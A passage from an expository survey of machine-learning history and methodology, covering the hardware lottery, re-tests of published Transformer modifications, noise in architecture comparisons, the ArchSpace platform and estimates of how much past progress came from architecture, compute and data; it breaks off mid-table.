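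A neural network spends most of its computing time on matrix multiplication, which consists of huge numbers of small, independent multiplications and additions. An ordinary processor (CPU) is good at complicated sequences of instructions, but it moves data to and from memory through one narrow channel, so it spends much of a matrix multiplication waiting for data. A graphics processor (GPU) does many simple operations at once. Engineers designed GPUs for games and film animation, and in the 2000s a few researchers tried running neural networks on them. In 2006 one group ran a convolutional network four times as fast on a GPU as on a CPU, and by 2011 another group had reached a sixtyfold speedup. Hooker also compares a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 CPU cores to recognise cats with a 2013 paper in which two CPU cores and four GPUs did the same task.

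Some people argued in essays as early as the 1980s that neural networks would require massive parallelism, and companies did build parallel computers. But Hooker says that most of those machines, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, favoured the logic programming then in fashion. The few chips made for neural networks were not developed further because there was no consumer market to pay for the next version. Software was also an obstacle because the standard AI languages, LISP and Prolog, suited rules and logic and were awkward for neural networks.

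Her oldest example is Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine of 1837, a general-purpose mechanical computer that he never built, partly because he could not get components made precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered several of its principles about a century later, when they had vacuum tubes to build with. Babbage had no way to show that his idea worked, so it did not influence them.

### AlexNet, a benchmark that worked

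The best counter-example to the worry about benchmarks is the ImageNet contest, which ended the long neglect of convolutional networks. The annual contest began in 2010 and ranked programs by top-five error, the share of pictures for which the correct label is not among the program's five best guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a network with 60 million weights trained on 1.3 million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives a top-five error of 18.9 per cent on the 2010 test pictures, considerably better than the previous best. A variant won the 2012 contest with 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, and within two years deep networks dominated the competition.

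The contest accepted any method and scored programs without regard to how they worked. The new design won by so much that its rivals could not attribute the gap to tuning or luck, so nobody had to change the test or argue for patience. The field also did not overlook the technique for long once it became practical to use. Between May 2011 and September 2012, a convolutional network by Dan Cireşan and colleagues, also running on GPUs, won at least four other image competitions.

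ImageNet was a training set as well as a test, which also helped. A network with 60 million weights can memorise a small dataset without learning anything useful, and most earlier collections of labelled pictures were small. Krizhevsky's team wrote that they could improve their results simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets, which suggests that a lack of computing power and data had held neural networks back.

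This success is limited evidence because the contest had existed for only two years when AlexNet won, so a better design could not have gone unnoticed there for long.

### Speech recognition and the case for worse scores

From the 1970s until about 2010, most speech recognisers relied on hidden Markov models. These models treat speech as a chain of hidden states, each roughly a fragment of a sound, and give each step from one state to the next a probability. A second component, usually a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell curves), estimates how well each short slice of audio fits each state. The recogniser then looks for the most probable sequence of words.

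Researchers measured progress by word error rate, which compares the output with a correct transcript:

word error rate = (substituted words + missing words + added words) / words in the transcript

The error rate can exceed 100 per cent because a system can add words that nobody spoke. If someone says "yes" and the system writes "yes it is", the error rate is 200 per cent.

Bourlard (1995), in the talk *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, attacked the habit of pursuing only methods that lowered the error rate. He argued that years of tuning had put the leading methods in a local minimum, so almost any sufficiently new approach would raise the error at first. He gave examples of work that had made recognition worse before improving it, including one case in which the error rate reached 130 per cent. Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) developed the talk into a long journal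 paper of the same title. Hermansky and Morgan (2003) restated its message in *Show What You Know*, with a drawing of an error curve that has several valleys.

The later paper adds a reason why the problem was hard to see. As reviewers and editors, Hermansky and Morgan had rarely received a paper that reported a failure without also reporting some success, and they suspected that authors were censoring themselves. They also described the systems of 2003 as collections of modules that had each lowered the error rate when added but often interfered with one another. Recalling an older remark, they compared this to doing long division with Roman numerals.

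Comparing the word error rates of machines and people showed how far speech recognition had to go, but not which approach would get it there. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) compared the two on six collections of speech and found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clear recordings of someone reading aloud.

Neural networks had been one of the candidates. In the early 1990s researchers used networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) to score the audio, but the benefit was too small to displace Gaussian mixtures. Some groups persisted, and Morgan, Ellis and colleagues, in *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, described a recogniser for broadcast news that combined a neural network with a Markov model. The breakthrough came with deeper networks. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in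 *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, reported these results on Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations, for systems trained on the same 309 hours of speech:

| Method of scoring the audio | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 27.4 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 29.4 |
| The same, with neighbouring slices of audio added to the input | 25.7 |
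| Neural network, seven hidden layers | 19.6 |
| The same, with better-aligned training labels and the smallest weights removed | 18.5 |

The first network was worse than the method it was meant to replace, as Bourlard would have predicted. The one-layer and seven-layer networks had about the same number of weights, so most of the later gain came from an architectural change, arranging the weights in more layers. To match the network's final result using Gaussian mixtures, researchers needed several additional techniques and nearly seven times as much speech.

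Bourlard was right that the field had to get past a dip in performance, but on Switchboard the dip was only about two percentage points, and researchers got past it soon after they could train deep networks. They could also insert the network into an existing recogniser without changing the rest, which helped. Getting past the dip would have been harder with a design that required a whole new system.

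In 2009, the first deep learning result in speech recognition was only slightly better than the best existing single system on TIMIT, a small standard test, according to *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013). Researchers at Microsoft then found that the two systems made very different mistakes, which encouraged them to continue. If they had compared only the overall scores, they might reasonably have stopped.

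### Chess and a goal met by a narrow system

*Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) traces how chess programs' scores rose for decades and the field reached the goal it had set. In 1965, the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended his use of scarce computer time by calling chess the fruit fly of AI, a simple subject through which to study a complicated one. Herbert Simon claimed that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect.

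In 1950, Claude Shannon described two ways for a computer to play chess. It could examine every line of play to a fixed depth, or it could use judgement to follow only the promising lines, as strong players do. Shannon preferred the selective method and expected the exhaustive one to be slow and weak. But the exhaustive method was easy to program, still worked despite mistakes in the code, and improved with every faster computer. Programmers soon added a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. If one move guarantees a draw and an opponent's reply to a second move wins your queen for nothing, the program can skip the other replies to the second move. After a program of this type won the first computer chess championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned selective search.

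Chess programs kept improving on the measure people watched, wins against ever stronger opponents, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Ensmenger thinks the field learned little theory from this work and, like Raji and colleagues, thinks it neglected other approaches. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, made the same complaint. Battles (2010), in *Chess Match (11)*, quotes him as saying it was as if geneticists after 1910 had organised fruit fly races and bred flies to win them.

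Whether the field lost something, as Ensmenger thinks, depends on what researchers would otherwise have done. Shannon's selective method eventually succeeded in Go, where programs used neural networks to pick out promising moves, but that took computing power that nobody had in the 1970s. Chess programs were excellent at chess, but Simon was wrong to assume that anything that played chess well would be intelligent in other ways.

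Like exhaustive search as Ensmenger describes it, the Transformer is simple to build, easy to modify and reliably better with more compute. These were good reasons to keep using exhaustive search, but they had nothing to do with how far it could ultimately go. The Transformer has a much wider range of uses, however. Chess programs could only play chess, whereas developers use one Transformer for translation, programming and many other tasks.

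### From LSTM to Transformer

For much of the apparent twenty-year stall between the LSTM (1997) and the Transformer (2017), the LSTM was itself neglected, so it dominated language only briefly. Deng and colleagues recall that speech researchers had dropped recurrent networks because they were hard to train, and that these networks had only recently returned, with excellent results in language modelling.

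The benchmark also worked well in machine translation, where researchers used BLEU, a score for how closely a program's word sequences match those of human translators. In 2017 the Transformer beat the previous best English-to-German score by more than two points, and language researchers adopted it within a few years. Researchers had already added attention to recurrent translation systems in 2014, and the Transformer's new step was to remove the recurrence.

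That step succeeded because of the hardware. For a text of 1,000 words, an LSTM takes 1,000 steps that must happen in order. Attention needs about 500,000 comparisons between pairs of words, but a chip with enough parallel units can do them together. On a 1997 processor, which did roughly one thing at a time, the LSTM would have been much faster. The Transformer does use far less compute than LSTMs, but that advantage depends on the chips researchers happened to have.

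### Do chips built for Transformers deepen the effect?

Hooker warned in 2020 that the hardware lottery would become more unequal as companies moved from general-purpose processors to chips built for neural networks. Developing a new chip took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million, which made economic sense only if the chip would be used for more than three years. Chip designers therefore optimised for models that already had customers.

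Her main example is the capsule network, a 2017 design intended to handle rotated objects and the way parts fit together into wholes better than convolutional networks do. Its unusual operations, including one in which groups of units repeatedly adjust which later group they send their output to, run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's neural network chips. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have become important, partly because testing them has been so expensive.

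*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that if designers optimise hardware for the Transformer, the field may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it one token at a time. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced a chip that runs only Transformers.

Text diffusion is a weak example, though, because many such models use Transformer layers. Most of the other alternatives under discussion, including the attention layers in hybrid models that need less computation, also consist largely of matrix multiplication and run well on the same chips. The hardware lottery is a much bigger obstacle to designs that depend on something else, such as irregular connections or brain-like circuits. Specialised chips therefore probably leave researchers free to try variations on the Transformer but make it hard to try anything very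 different. That could produce a steady supply of new architectures that all resemble the Transformer.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges researchers to write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to make the chips. The largest AI companies of 2026 could easily afford the $30 million to $80 million that Hooker quotes for a chip. They could build one for a rival neural network design if they had strong evidence that the design was better, but they would need the chip to get much of that evidence.

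### Missing ideas and missing machines

It matters whether these stalls happened because nobody had the right idea or because nobody could run it. One way to tell is to imagine sending the successful paper back in time and ask whether researchers then could have run its method.

AlexNet would have been of little use in 1990. It trained for five to six days on two GPUs, or about 11 GPU-days. If a GPU trained such a network sixty times as fast as a CPU, a single CPU of AlexNet's time would have needed nearly two years. Hooker estimates that processor performance grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, which implies roughly a hundredfold growth from 1990 to 2010. A 1990 processor would then have needed about 180 years. These estimates are crude, but an error of a factor of ten would not change the conclusion. The labelled images needed for training did not exist in 1990 either. Researchers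 did train small convolutional networks at the time, but these did not work well enough to persuade everyone else.

Speech recognition is a more mixed case. Deng and colleagues credit the revival of neural networks there to deeper networks, better starting weights, much faster hardware, and a larger set of output categories. The breakthrough began with a 2006 method for training a network one layer at a time before adjusting the whole. Researchers later found that they could do without this method if they had plenty of labelled speech and chose the scale of the initial weights carefully, so anyone trying to identify the missing idea in 2009 would probably have picked the wrong one.

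The same paper describes a clear case of a missing idea. Speech researchers had tried convolutional networks early on and given up, probably because they slid the filters along time, where the hidden Markov model already handled variation. When researchers slid the filters across frequency instead, the networks could adjust for differences between speakers' vocal tracts, and the results were much better. Faster chips made it easier to try again, but they would not have fixed the problem by themselves.

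Both were probably missing for the perceptron. The Transformer looks more like a case of a missing idea, but researchers found it within about three years of adding attention to translation systems.

A stall caused by a lack of compute tends to end when chips improve, often suddenly, and people who know the neglected method can see it coming. There is no similar warning of when a stall caused by a missing idea will end. Developers now have far more compute than in 2012, so a repeat of AlexNet would need a design that suits a different type of chip, or one that works well only at a scale nobody has tried. It is harder to say anything about missing ideas.

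### How much weight the cases can bear

These five cases are a small sample, and some overlap. GPUs ended the wait in both image and speech recognition, and Geoffrey Hinton co-wrote landmark papers in both fields, so it may be more accurate to count those two cases as one.

Hindsight also makes the neglected method look more obvious than it was. Bourlard's 1995 list included neural methods alongside ideas about human perception and about merging separate parts of the recogniser, and a funder at the time could not have known which deserved ten years of support. The eventual winners wrote much of the record, including the speech papers, and Olazaran found that researchers on the winning side rewrite the history.

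The largest gap in the record is the good ideas that nobody ever revived. Hooker asks which of today's failures would be successes with different hardware and software. Hermansky and Morgan's observation about unpublished failures makes the gap worse, since other researchers can't revisit an idea they never read about. The known cases therefore probably understate how often fields miss something. They also leave out the times when researchers were right to ignore a struggling alternative, so they exaggerate how often an unpopular method deserves another chance. These errors work in opposite directions and nobody knows their size, which makes it hard for forecasters to estimate from this record how often breakthroughs come.

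## Controlled re-tests of published architecture improvements

Researchers published dozens of changes to the Transformer in its first few years, usually reporting that the change beat the original. The widely used language models of the time adopted few of them. Perhaps the 2017 design was so good that little could improve it, or perhaps the gains did not hold outside the experiments that produced them. To investigate, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt many of the changes and compared them under the same conditions in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*

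### Fifty-one variants of one network

The baseline was a Transformer with 223 million weights, tiny by today's standards. It had a 12-layer encoder that read the input and a 12-layer decoder that wrote the output. It already differed from the 2017 design in two small ways that make training easier.

They pretrained every variant on about 34 billion tokens of web text, with some stretches blanked out for the model to fill in. Each model then trained further on three tasks: SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE; XSum, in which the model writes short summaries of news articles; and WebQuestions, factual questions that the model must answer from memory. Separately, they trained each design from scratch to translate English into German. For nearly every variant, they kept either the number of weights or the amount of arithmetic close to the baseline's.

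They also used the same hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training, for almost all the variants. One of these is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. To catch mistakes in their code, they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check it. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct.

Of the 51 variants, 15 finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline. Only six of those also beat it on all three tasks and on translation. The table gives some of the results.

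| Design | Weights (millions) | Operations (trillions) | Final loss | SuperGLUE | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223 | 11.1 | 1.838 | 71.66 | 26.62 |
| SwiGLU | 223 | 11.1 | 1.789 | 76.00 | 27.02 |
| RMS normalisation | 223 | 11.1 | 1.821 | 75.45 | 27.14 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100 | 11.7 | 1.758 | 75.38 | 26.81 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 232 | 16.3 | 1.821 | 76.77 | 26.82 |
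| Evolved Transformer | 217 | 9.9 | 1.863 | 73.67 | 26.58 |
| Transparent attention | 223 | 11.1 | 1.874 | 54.31 | 26.80 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 | 40.0 | 2.053 | 70.13 | 23.91 |
| Dynamic convolution | 257 | 11.8 | 2.047 | 58.30 | 17.03 |

SwiGLU and RMS normalisation are minor changes. SwiGLU replaces a simple function inside each layer with one in which part of the signal controls how strongly the rest passes through, and RMS normalisation uses less computation to keep a layer's numbers within a standard range. The Switch Transformer stores many alternative blocks of weights and uses one for each token, so it has five times as many weights as the baseline but needs about the same amount of arithmetic. The mixture of softmaxes, which changes how the model calculates its final probabilities, lowered the loss but ran almost 40 per cent slower.

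The more ambitious redesigns did badly. The Evolved Transformer, found by an automated evolutionary search that began with the original Transformer, scored 10.76 on summarisation, against 17.78 for the original. The Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, also did badly. Dynamic convolution, which replaces attention with sliding filters, scored almost ten BLEU points lower on translation. Transparent attention, which adds shortcuts between the encoder's layers, slightly improved translation but lowered the SuperGLUE score by 17 points, so a paper that tested it only on translation could honestly have reported a gain.

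Narang and colleagues found that most of the successful changes were minor, added weights or running time, or had been invented in the codebase used for the tests. The Switch Transformer and some versions of the Synthesizer were invented there. William Fedus, a co-inventor of the Switch Transformer, and Yi Tay, a co-inventor of the Synthesizer, also co-authored the re-test, as did Noam Shazeer, who had proposed SwiGLU. Their involvement need not mean favouritism. People who develop a method in one codebase probably adjust many small details until it works there, and they write down few of them. A method that depends on such details might work only for its inventors.

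### How far to trust the re-test

The SuperGLUE scores look less reliable than the losses. Four of the variants only redistributed the baseline's weights across more or fewer layers. All four beat the baseline on SuperGLUE, by 1.9 to 4.8 points, although three had a higher loss. It would be odd if 6 layers and 24 layers were both better than the baseline's 12. The baseline's SuperGLUE score may have come out low by chance, in which case part of SwiGLU's gain of more than four points is not a real improvement.

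The loss result is more reliable because the team ran the first eighth of pretraining five times for each variant. The baseline's loss at that stage varied by about 0.005 between runs, and SwiGLU's loss was 0.055 lower, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Fixed hyperparameters are a bigger problem. Narang and colleagues had copied their pretraining method from T5, an earlier Transformer project, so the settings suited the baseline. They tried to find better settings for the Universal Transformer, whose inventors had reported that it beat the ordinary Transformer. Its loss after an eighth of the usual training was 2.40, against 2.18 for the baseline. Only two of the 25 configurations they tried improved on that, and the better one reached 2.265, still worse than the baseline.

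They argued that a truly useful change should work without special tuning, and that if settings were the main problem, a few more variants would have done well by chance. This standard is sensible for a developer who wants a safe improvement, but harsh for an unfamiliar design, since researchers had spent years learning how to train ordinary Transformers. Twenty-five attempts do not settle whether the Universal Transformer could have performed well.

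The results have proved a good guide to what other people could use. By 2026, researchers treated SwiGLU and RMS normalisation as parts of a standard Transformer.

### The same pattern in other fields

Re-tests had also undercut published results in several other fields at around the same time. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, used automated search to tune the hyperparameters of the LSTM and of newer recurrent designs that researchers believed had overtaken it. The LSTM, which had hardly changed since 1997, performed best. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, cited this as a case in which papers had credited complicated architectures with gains that came from better tuning.

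Some of the apparent progress between the LSTM and the Transformer was therefore not real, because the LSTM could have performed that well earlier if someone had tuned it with the same care.

*Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 neural methods for recommending products or films, all from leading conferences. Only seven could be reproduced with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar customers liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

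Metric learning trains a network to place similar items close together, such as two photographs of the same bird species. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that years of reported gains shrank to very little when every method used the same network and tuning procedure. Some earlier papers had given the new method a stronger network than the old one.

Pruning removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues reviewed 81 papers in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020) and found that researchers had used so many different datasets, networks and measures that nobody could tell how much the field had progressed.

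These studies cover many kinds of neural methods, not only architectures. They are also not a random sample, since people are more likely to re-test a field when they already suspect a problem. Still, they show that researchers can keep publishing record results for years with little or no real improvement in their methods, even when nobody cheats.

### How a useless change can win

Suppose a researcher invents 20 changes to a network, none of which makes any difference. She trains each one once and trains the baseline once. Only random variation separates the 21 runs, so the baseline has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest, and there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one useless change will appear to be an improvement. If she writes a paper about that change and leaves out the other 19, she can report its result accurately even though the improvement is due to chance.

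The size of the false gain depends on the noise. With run-to-run variation of 0.005, the best of 20 useless variants would typically beat the average by about 0.009. That is far smaller than SwiGLU's lead but larger than many published differences. Rerunning the winner and the baseline several times usually exposes the mistake.

Unequal tuning can also make a new design look better than it is, even without luck. A researcher adjusts the learning rate for her new design until it trains well, but takes the baseline's score from an old paper or runs the baseline with default settings. In *ArchSpace*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one baseline network 11 times with different learning rates and batch sizes (the amount of text the network processes before each update to its weights). The final loss ranged from 2.488 to 2.512. Their other baseline, which had a different architecture and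 was not tuned, scored 2.537. The spread from tuning alone was about half the gap between the best tuned run and the untuned baseline.

A real gain can also come from something other than the advertised idea. Lipton and Steinhardt complained that authors often proposed several changes together without ablations, when only one was responsible for the improvement. They thought peer review encouraged this because reviewers valued technical novelty. A paper with a new kind of layer looks more impressive than one that reports a better learning rate, even if the learning rate produced the entire gain.

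Researchers who examined a reading comprehension test built from news articles found that 73 per cent of the questions could be answered from a single sentence and only 2 per cent required several. Simpler networks, and even linear classifiers, then beat the elaborate architectures previously tested on it. Both the small design changes and the benchmark were misleading, because answering the questions hardly required the ability that the new architectures were supposed to add.

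Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledged that ablation can take too much computation and that there are other ways to understand a method, such as studying its errors. They included their own earlier papers among their examples of bad habits.

### Three phases, one phase and seed 42

Recent work has these problems too. *Three-Phase Transformer* (Abu Ayyash, 2026) describes a design inspired by three-phase electrical power, in which three alternating currents are a third of a cycle apart. The design splits the list of numbers that represents each token into three equal groups and rotates them by angles 120 degrees apart. Abu Ayyash compared it with a single-group version, using networks of about 123 million weights trained on Wikipedia text.

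The measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 16 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

Every training run starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. With seed 42, three phases beat one phase at all 30 checkpoints during training and at the end. In much smaller networks, one phase had done better. Abu Ayyash interpreted the reversal as an effect of scale, with the constraint of three linked groups hurting a small network but helping a larger one. He then repeated the comparison with two more seeds.

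| Seed | Three phases (perplexity) | One phase (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.24 | 16.11 |
| 42 | 16.06 | 16.17 |
| 100 | 16.21 | 16.01 |
| Average | 16.17 | 16.09 |

Seed 42 was the best of the three seeds for the three-phase version and the worst for the one-phase version. On average the one-phase version was ahead by 0.08, with an uncertainty of 0.09, so the two were indistinguishable. The difference that scale had seemed to explain was probably noise. The 30 checkpoints all came from one pair of runs, and a run that starts with an advantage may keep it throughout, so they amount to one observation.

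Abu Ayyash reported all this himself and concluded that the number three is not what makes the design work. His main claim is that the whole design beats an ordinary Transformer, with a perplexity of 16.06 against 17.31. He ran the ordinary Transformer only once at this size, but the gap is about 13 times the variation between seeds he measured for his own design, so it is unlikely to be luck.

It is less clear which part of the design caused the improvement. The ordinary Transformer multiplied its token vectors by a scaling factor that the new design dropped. In an earlier test on a network of 5.5 million weights, removing that factor, together with a second one that mostly cancelled it, cut the new design's perplexity by 3 per cent. Some of the 7 per cent improvement at the larger size may therefore come from the scaling rather than from phases. Running the ordinary Transformer without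 the factor would show how much of it does.

He also compared his network with older ones on the same text. One was a network of similar size based on GPT-2, whose design was several years older. It made better predictions after much more pretraining on other text. Even a real gain from architecture can be smaller than the gain from more data.

### Comparing designs at several sizes

Most of the re-tests above used a single size of network, so they could not show whether a gain would grow or shrink with scale. ArchSpace, a public platform that researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and several Chinese universities launched in November 2026, is meant to address this. Contributors post a proposal that states the change, the baseline and the test plan. They then submit their code, training logs and results, including failed trials, and other researchers check whether the evidence supports the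 conclusion. If enough people take part, the platform will reduce the number of unpublished failures, which Hermansky and Morgan complained about in speech recognition.

The first phase compares the new design with a baseline at five compute budgets: 10^18, 3 × 10^18, 10^19, 3 × 10^19 and 10^20 FLOPs. Both designs use the same training text, the same division of text into tokens and the same test data. Contributors can choose among three levels of effort:

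- They train one model per budget and reuse the baseline's model size, amount of text, learning rate and batch size.
- They try four to six model sizes at each budget and reuse only the learning rate and batch size.
- They also search for the best learning rate and batch size for the new design.

In the first option, contributors fit a scaling law to the five losses, which gives a curve for each design. The new design counts as an improvement if, at some point along its curve, no other design reaches a lower loss with the same compute. Testing at a single budget would not be enough, because a design that does worse than another at 10^18 FLOPs could do better at 10^20.

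Wang and colleagues tested whether such curves could predict the loss of models that weren't used to draw them. They trained four more models, using up to about ten times as much compute as the largest on the ladder, and every prediction was within half a per cent of the measured loss. That is impressive, but an error of half a per cent in the loss is equivalent to a difference of about 12 per cent in compute. This estimate comes from two of the extra runs, where 2.2 times the compute lowered the loss from 2.629 to 2.542. The method should therefore detect a design that saves a third of the compute, but it may miss one that saves a twentieth.

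In the second phase, contributors train models with 1 billion weights on about 150 billion tokens, then on 10 billion tokens in much longer passages. They test the models on mathematics, question answering and the use of long texts. This phase is meant to catch gains that disappear during longer training.

Wang and colleagues insist on comparing finished runs. They did 11 runs with different settings, lowering the learning rate over the last fifth of pretraining, as is common practice. Just before this began, the run that eventually finished first was in eighth place and the run in first place went on to finish last, so stopping then to save money would have meant choosing the worst settings.

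After 150 billion tokens of training, the two baselines scored 25.7 and 22.8 per cent on the science questions of MMLU, about what guessing would give on an exam with four options per question. After the final stage, they scored 42.3 and 36.2 per cent. Comparing small models on such an exam too early would therefore mostly measure noise.

ArchSpace's two baselines, Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3, are both hybrid architectures. So far ArchSpace offers these baselines and a procedure, but it has not yet reported results on new designs.

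### Who gets cited

Wang and colleagues also surveyed papers on language model architecture published between November 2023 and October 2026. They found 2,919, or about 80 a month. About a third were written entirely by university or independent researchers, and these received less than 10 per cent of the citations.

The survey defined academic work narrowly, counting a paper as industrial if even one author worked for a company, a government body or a research institute outside a university. The researchers also didn't adjust citation counts for the age of the papers. People also cite company papers just because they used the company's model, and those citations are weak evidence of how much they learned from its architecture.

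Even so, the imbalance probably matters for the lost-decades claim. If most researchers build on designs from a few companies, a better idea from elsewhere may go untested at any serious scale. The survey cannot show that such ideas exist. Industrial papers may also receive more attention because companies have the resources to test ideas properly, which would make it reasonable to trust those papers more.

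### The price of a fair test

Re-tests have discredited a good deal of supposed progress, which supports the small-steps claim. They have also confirmed that some improvements, such as SwiGLU and RMS normalisation, work when other researchers use them. Under a scaling law, even a slight fall in loss can match the gain from a lot of extra compute. Narang's results therefore don't show that architecture research achieved nothing after 2017, because some of the variants tested did beat the baseline.

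Fair testing also takes the most compute for the designs that differ most from the current one. Wang and colleagues used about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOPs to find good settings for Qwen3.5 in the second phase, 11 times as many as a single run with the settings they chose. A contributor whose design closely resembles Qwen3.5 can reuse those settings and do only one run. Someone with a very different design has to repeat the search or accept a comparison that favours the baseline. The fair experiment that needs the least compute is therefore a small modification of an existing hybrid, so even a well-run system of re-tests gives researchers with little money a reason to make only small changes.

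ArchSpace also tested designs only at small scale. The largest budget in its first phase was 10^20 FLOPs, and the extra runs reached 10^21. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOPs. Nobody has publicly tested the range between 10^21 and 10^26, a factor of 100,000. A design that is weak at 10^20 FLOPs is probably weak at 10^21, but some designs show their advantage only at larger scale, and a company that rejects one after a small test may never discover that advantage.

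## Experiments that split past gains between architecture, compute and data

A re-test shows whether one change beats a baseline in one experiment, but not how much of the past decade's progress came from architecture, because developers also spent far more on compute and collected better data. To compare these causes, researchers express each one as a compute-equivalent gain.

### Measuring a method in FLOPs

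Suppose an old method reaches a certain loss with C FLOPs. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method, written f(C), is the number that makes this true:

compute the new method needs for the same loss = C / f(C)

A value below 1 means the new method needs more compute than the old one at that scale.

If the old method's error above the floor falls as C^(−g) and the new method's falls as C^(−h), then the gain f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − g/h). Many studies have treated the gain as constant, which is valid only when g and h are equal.

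### The 22,000-fold estimate

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) give the best-known estimate, that better algorithms made the pretraining of language models about 22,000 times as efficient in roughly a decade. They collected the sizes, amounts of training data and scores for predicting standard collections of text of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a single scaling law to these figures, in which each weight and each token of data counted for more every year. When a later model did as well as an earlier one on less compute, they attributed the difference to algorithmic progress.

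By this method, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues extended a slightly faster rate from 2014 to 2023 to get a 22,000-fold gain. Over the same nine years, halving every 8.4 months gives about 7,400-fold, and the ends of the range give about 190-fold and 17 million-fold. They called their extrapolation naive, and their data include no gain as large as 10,000-fold.

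Physical training compute grew by an estimated millionfold over the same period. Because the two factors multiply, researchers compare their logarithms, which gives compute nearly 60 per cent of the combined improvement. A separate calculation, which averaged each factor's contribution over the different orders in which the factors could be added, attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to larger networks and datasets. Between an early Transformer of 2018 and GPT-3, the share was 93 per cent.

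Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer gave a 7.2-fold gain over earlier designs (range 3.3 to 45.7), or about a fifth of all algorithmic progress. But they assumed that the Transformer lowers error by the same proportion at every scale, so they could not have detected an advantage that grows with scale. They also could not separate better algorithms from better data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year.

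### Rebuilding the total from its parts

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, since revised), Hans Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, tried to find which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a Transformer of 3.6 million weights, made from parts that were standard by 2023. They swapped one part at a time for an older alternative and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss.

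Most of the gains were small. Applying RMS normalisation before each operation instead of after it gave a 1.87-fold gain. AdamW, a rule for updating the weights from errors, gave a 1.67-fold gain over a simpler rule. Rotary encoding, which represents the order of the tokens, gave 1.44-fold, and SwiGLU gave 1.17-fold. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

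The gains also did not multiply. Multiplying the separate gains from four of the changes since 2017 gives 3.55-fold, but when the team reverted all four at once, this removed only a 1.33-fold gain. The older parts had worked reasonably well together, and each did worse as the only old part in a modern network. Removing one component at a time can therefore exaggerate what that component contributed.

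At this tiny scale, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Even after the team added estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts (a design that uses only some of its weights for each token), the total was only about 76-fold.

To look for gains that grow with scale, they then trained LSTMs, modern Transformers and "retro" Transformers with older parts, at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and tuned the learning rate separately for each family. Error above a floor of 1.9 fell with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro version and 0.067 for the LSTM. So replacing the LSTM with a Transformer made error fall faster with scale, but later refinements to the Transformer hardly changed that rate.

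With those exponents, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9-fold at one loss and 29-fold at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. If this trend is extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023, the gain reaches 352-fold, even for a Transformer with the older parts.

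The other gain that grows with scale is Chinchilla rebalancing, named after a 2022 language model. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens, so with fixed compute, a larger network means less training text. A rule that Kaplan and others published in 2020 favoured larger networks, but the Chinchilla researchers found that weights and tokens should grow at about the same rate. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, Kaplan's rule gives a network of about 50 billion weights trained on 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives about 6 billion weights and 370 billion tokens. Following the Chinchilla rule, a developer could match the loss of Kaplan's network with 3.7 times less compute. At 10^20 FLOPs the reduction is only about 1.2-fold. Rebalancing changes the training plan but not the architecture, and nobody knows how many developers followed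 Kaplan's rule.

The reconstruction for 2023 looks like this:

| Step | Gain | Share of total (by logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
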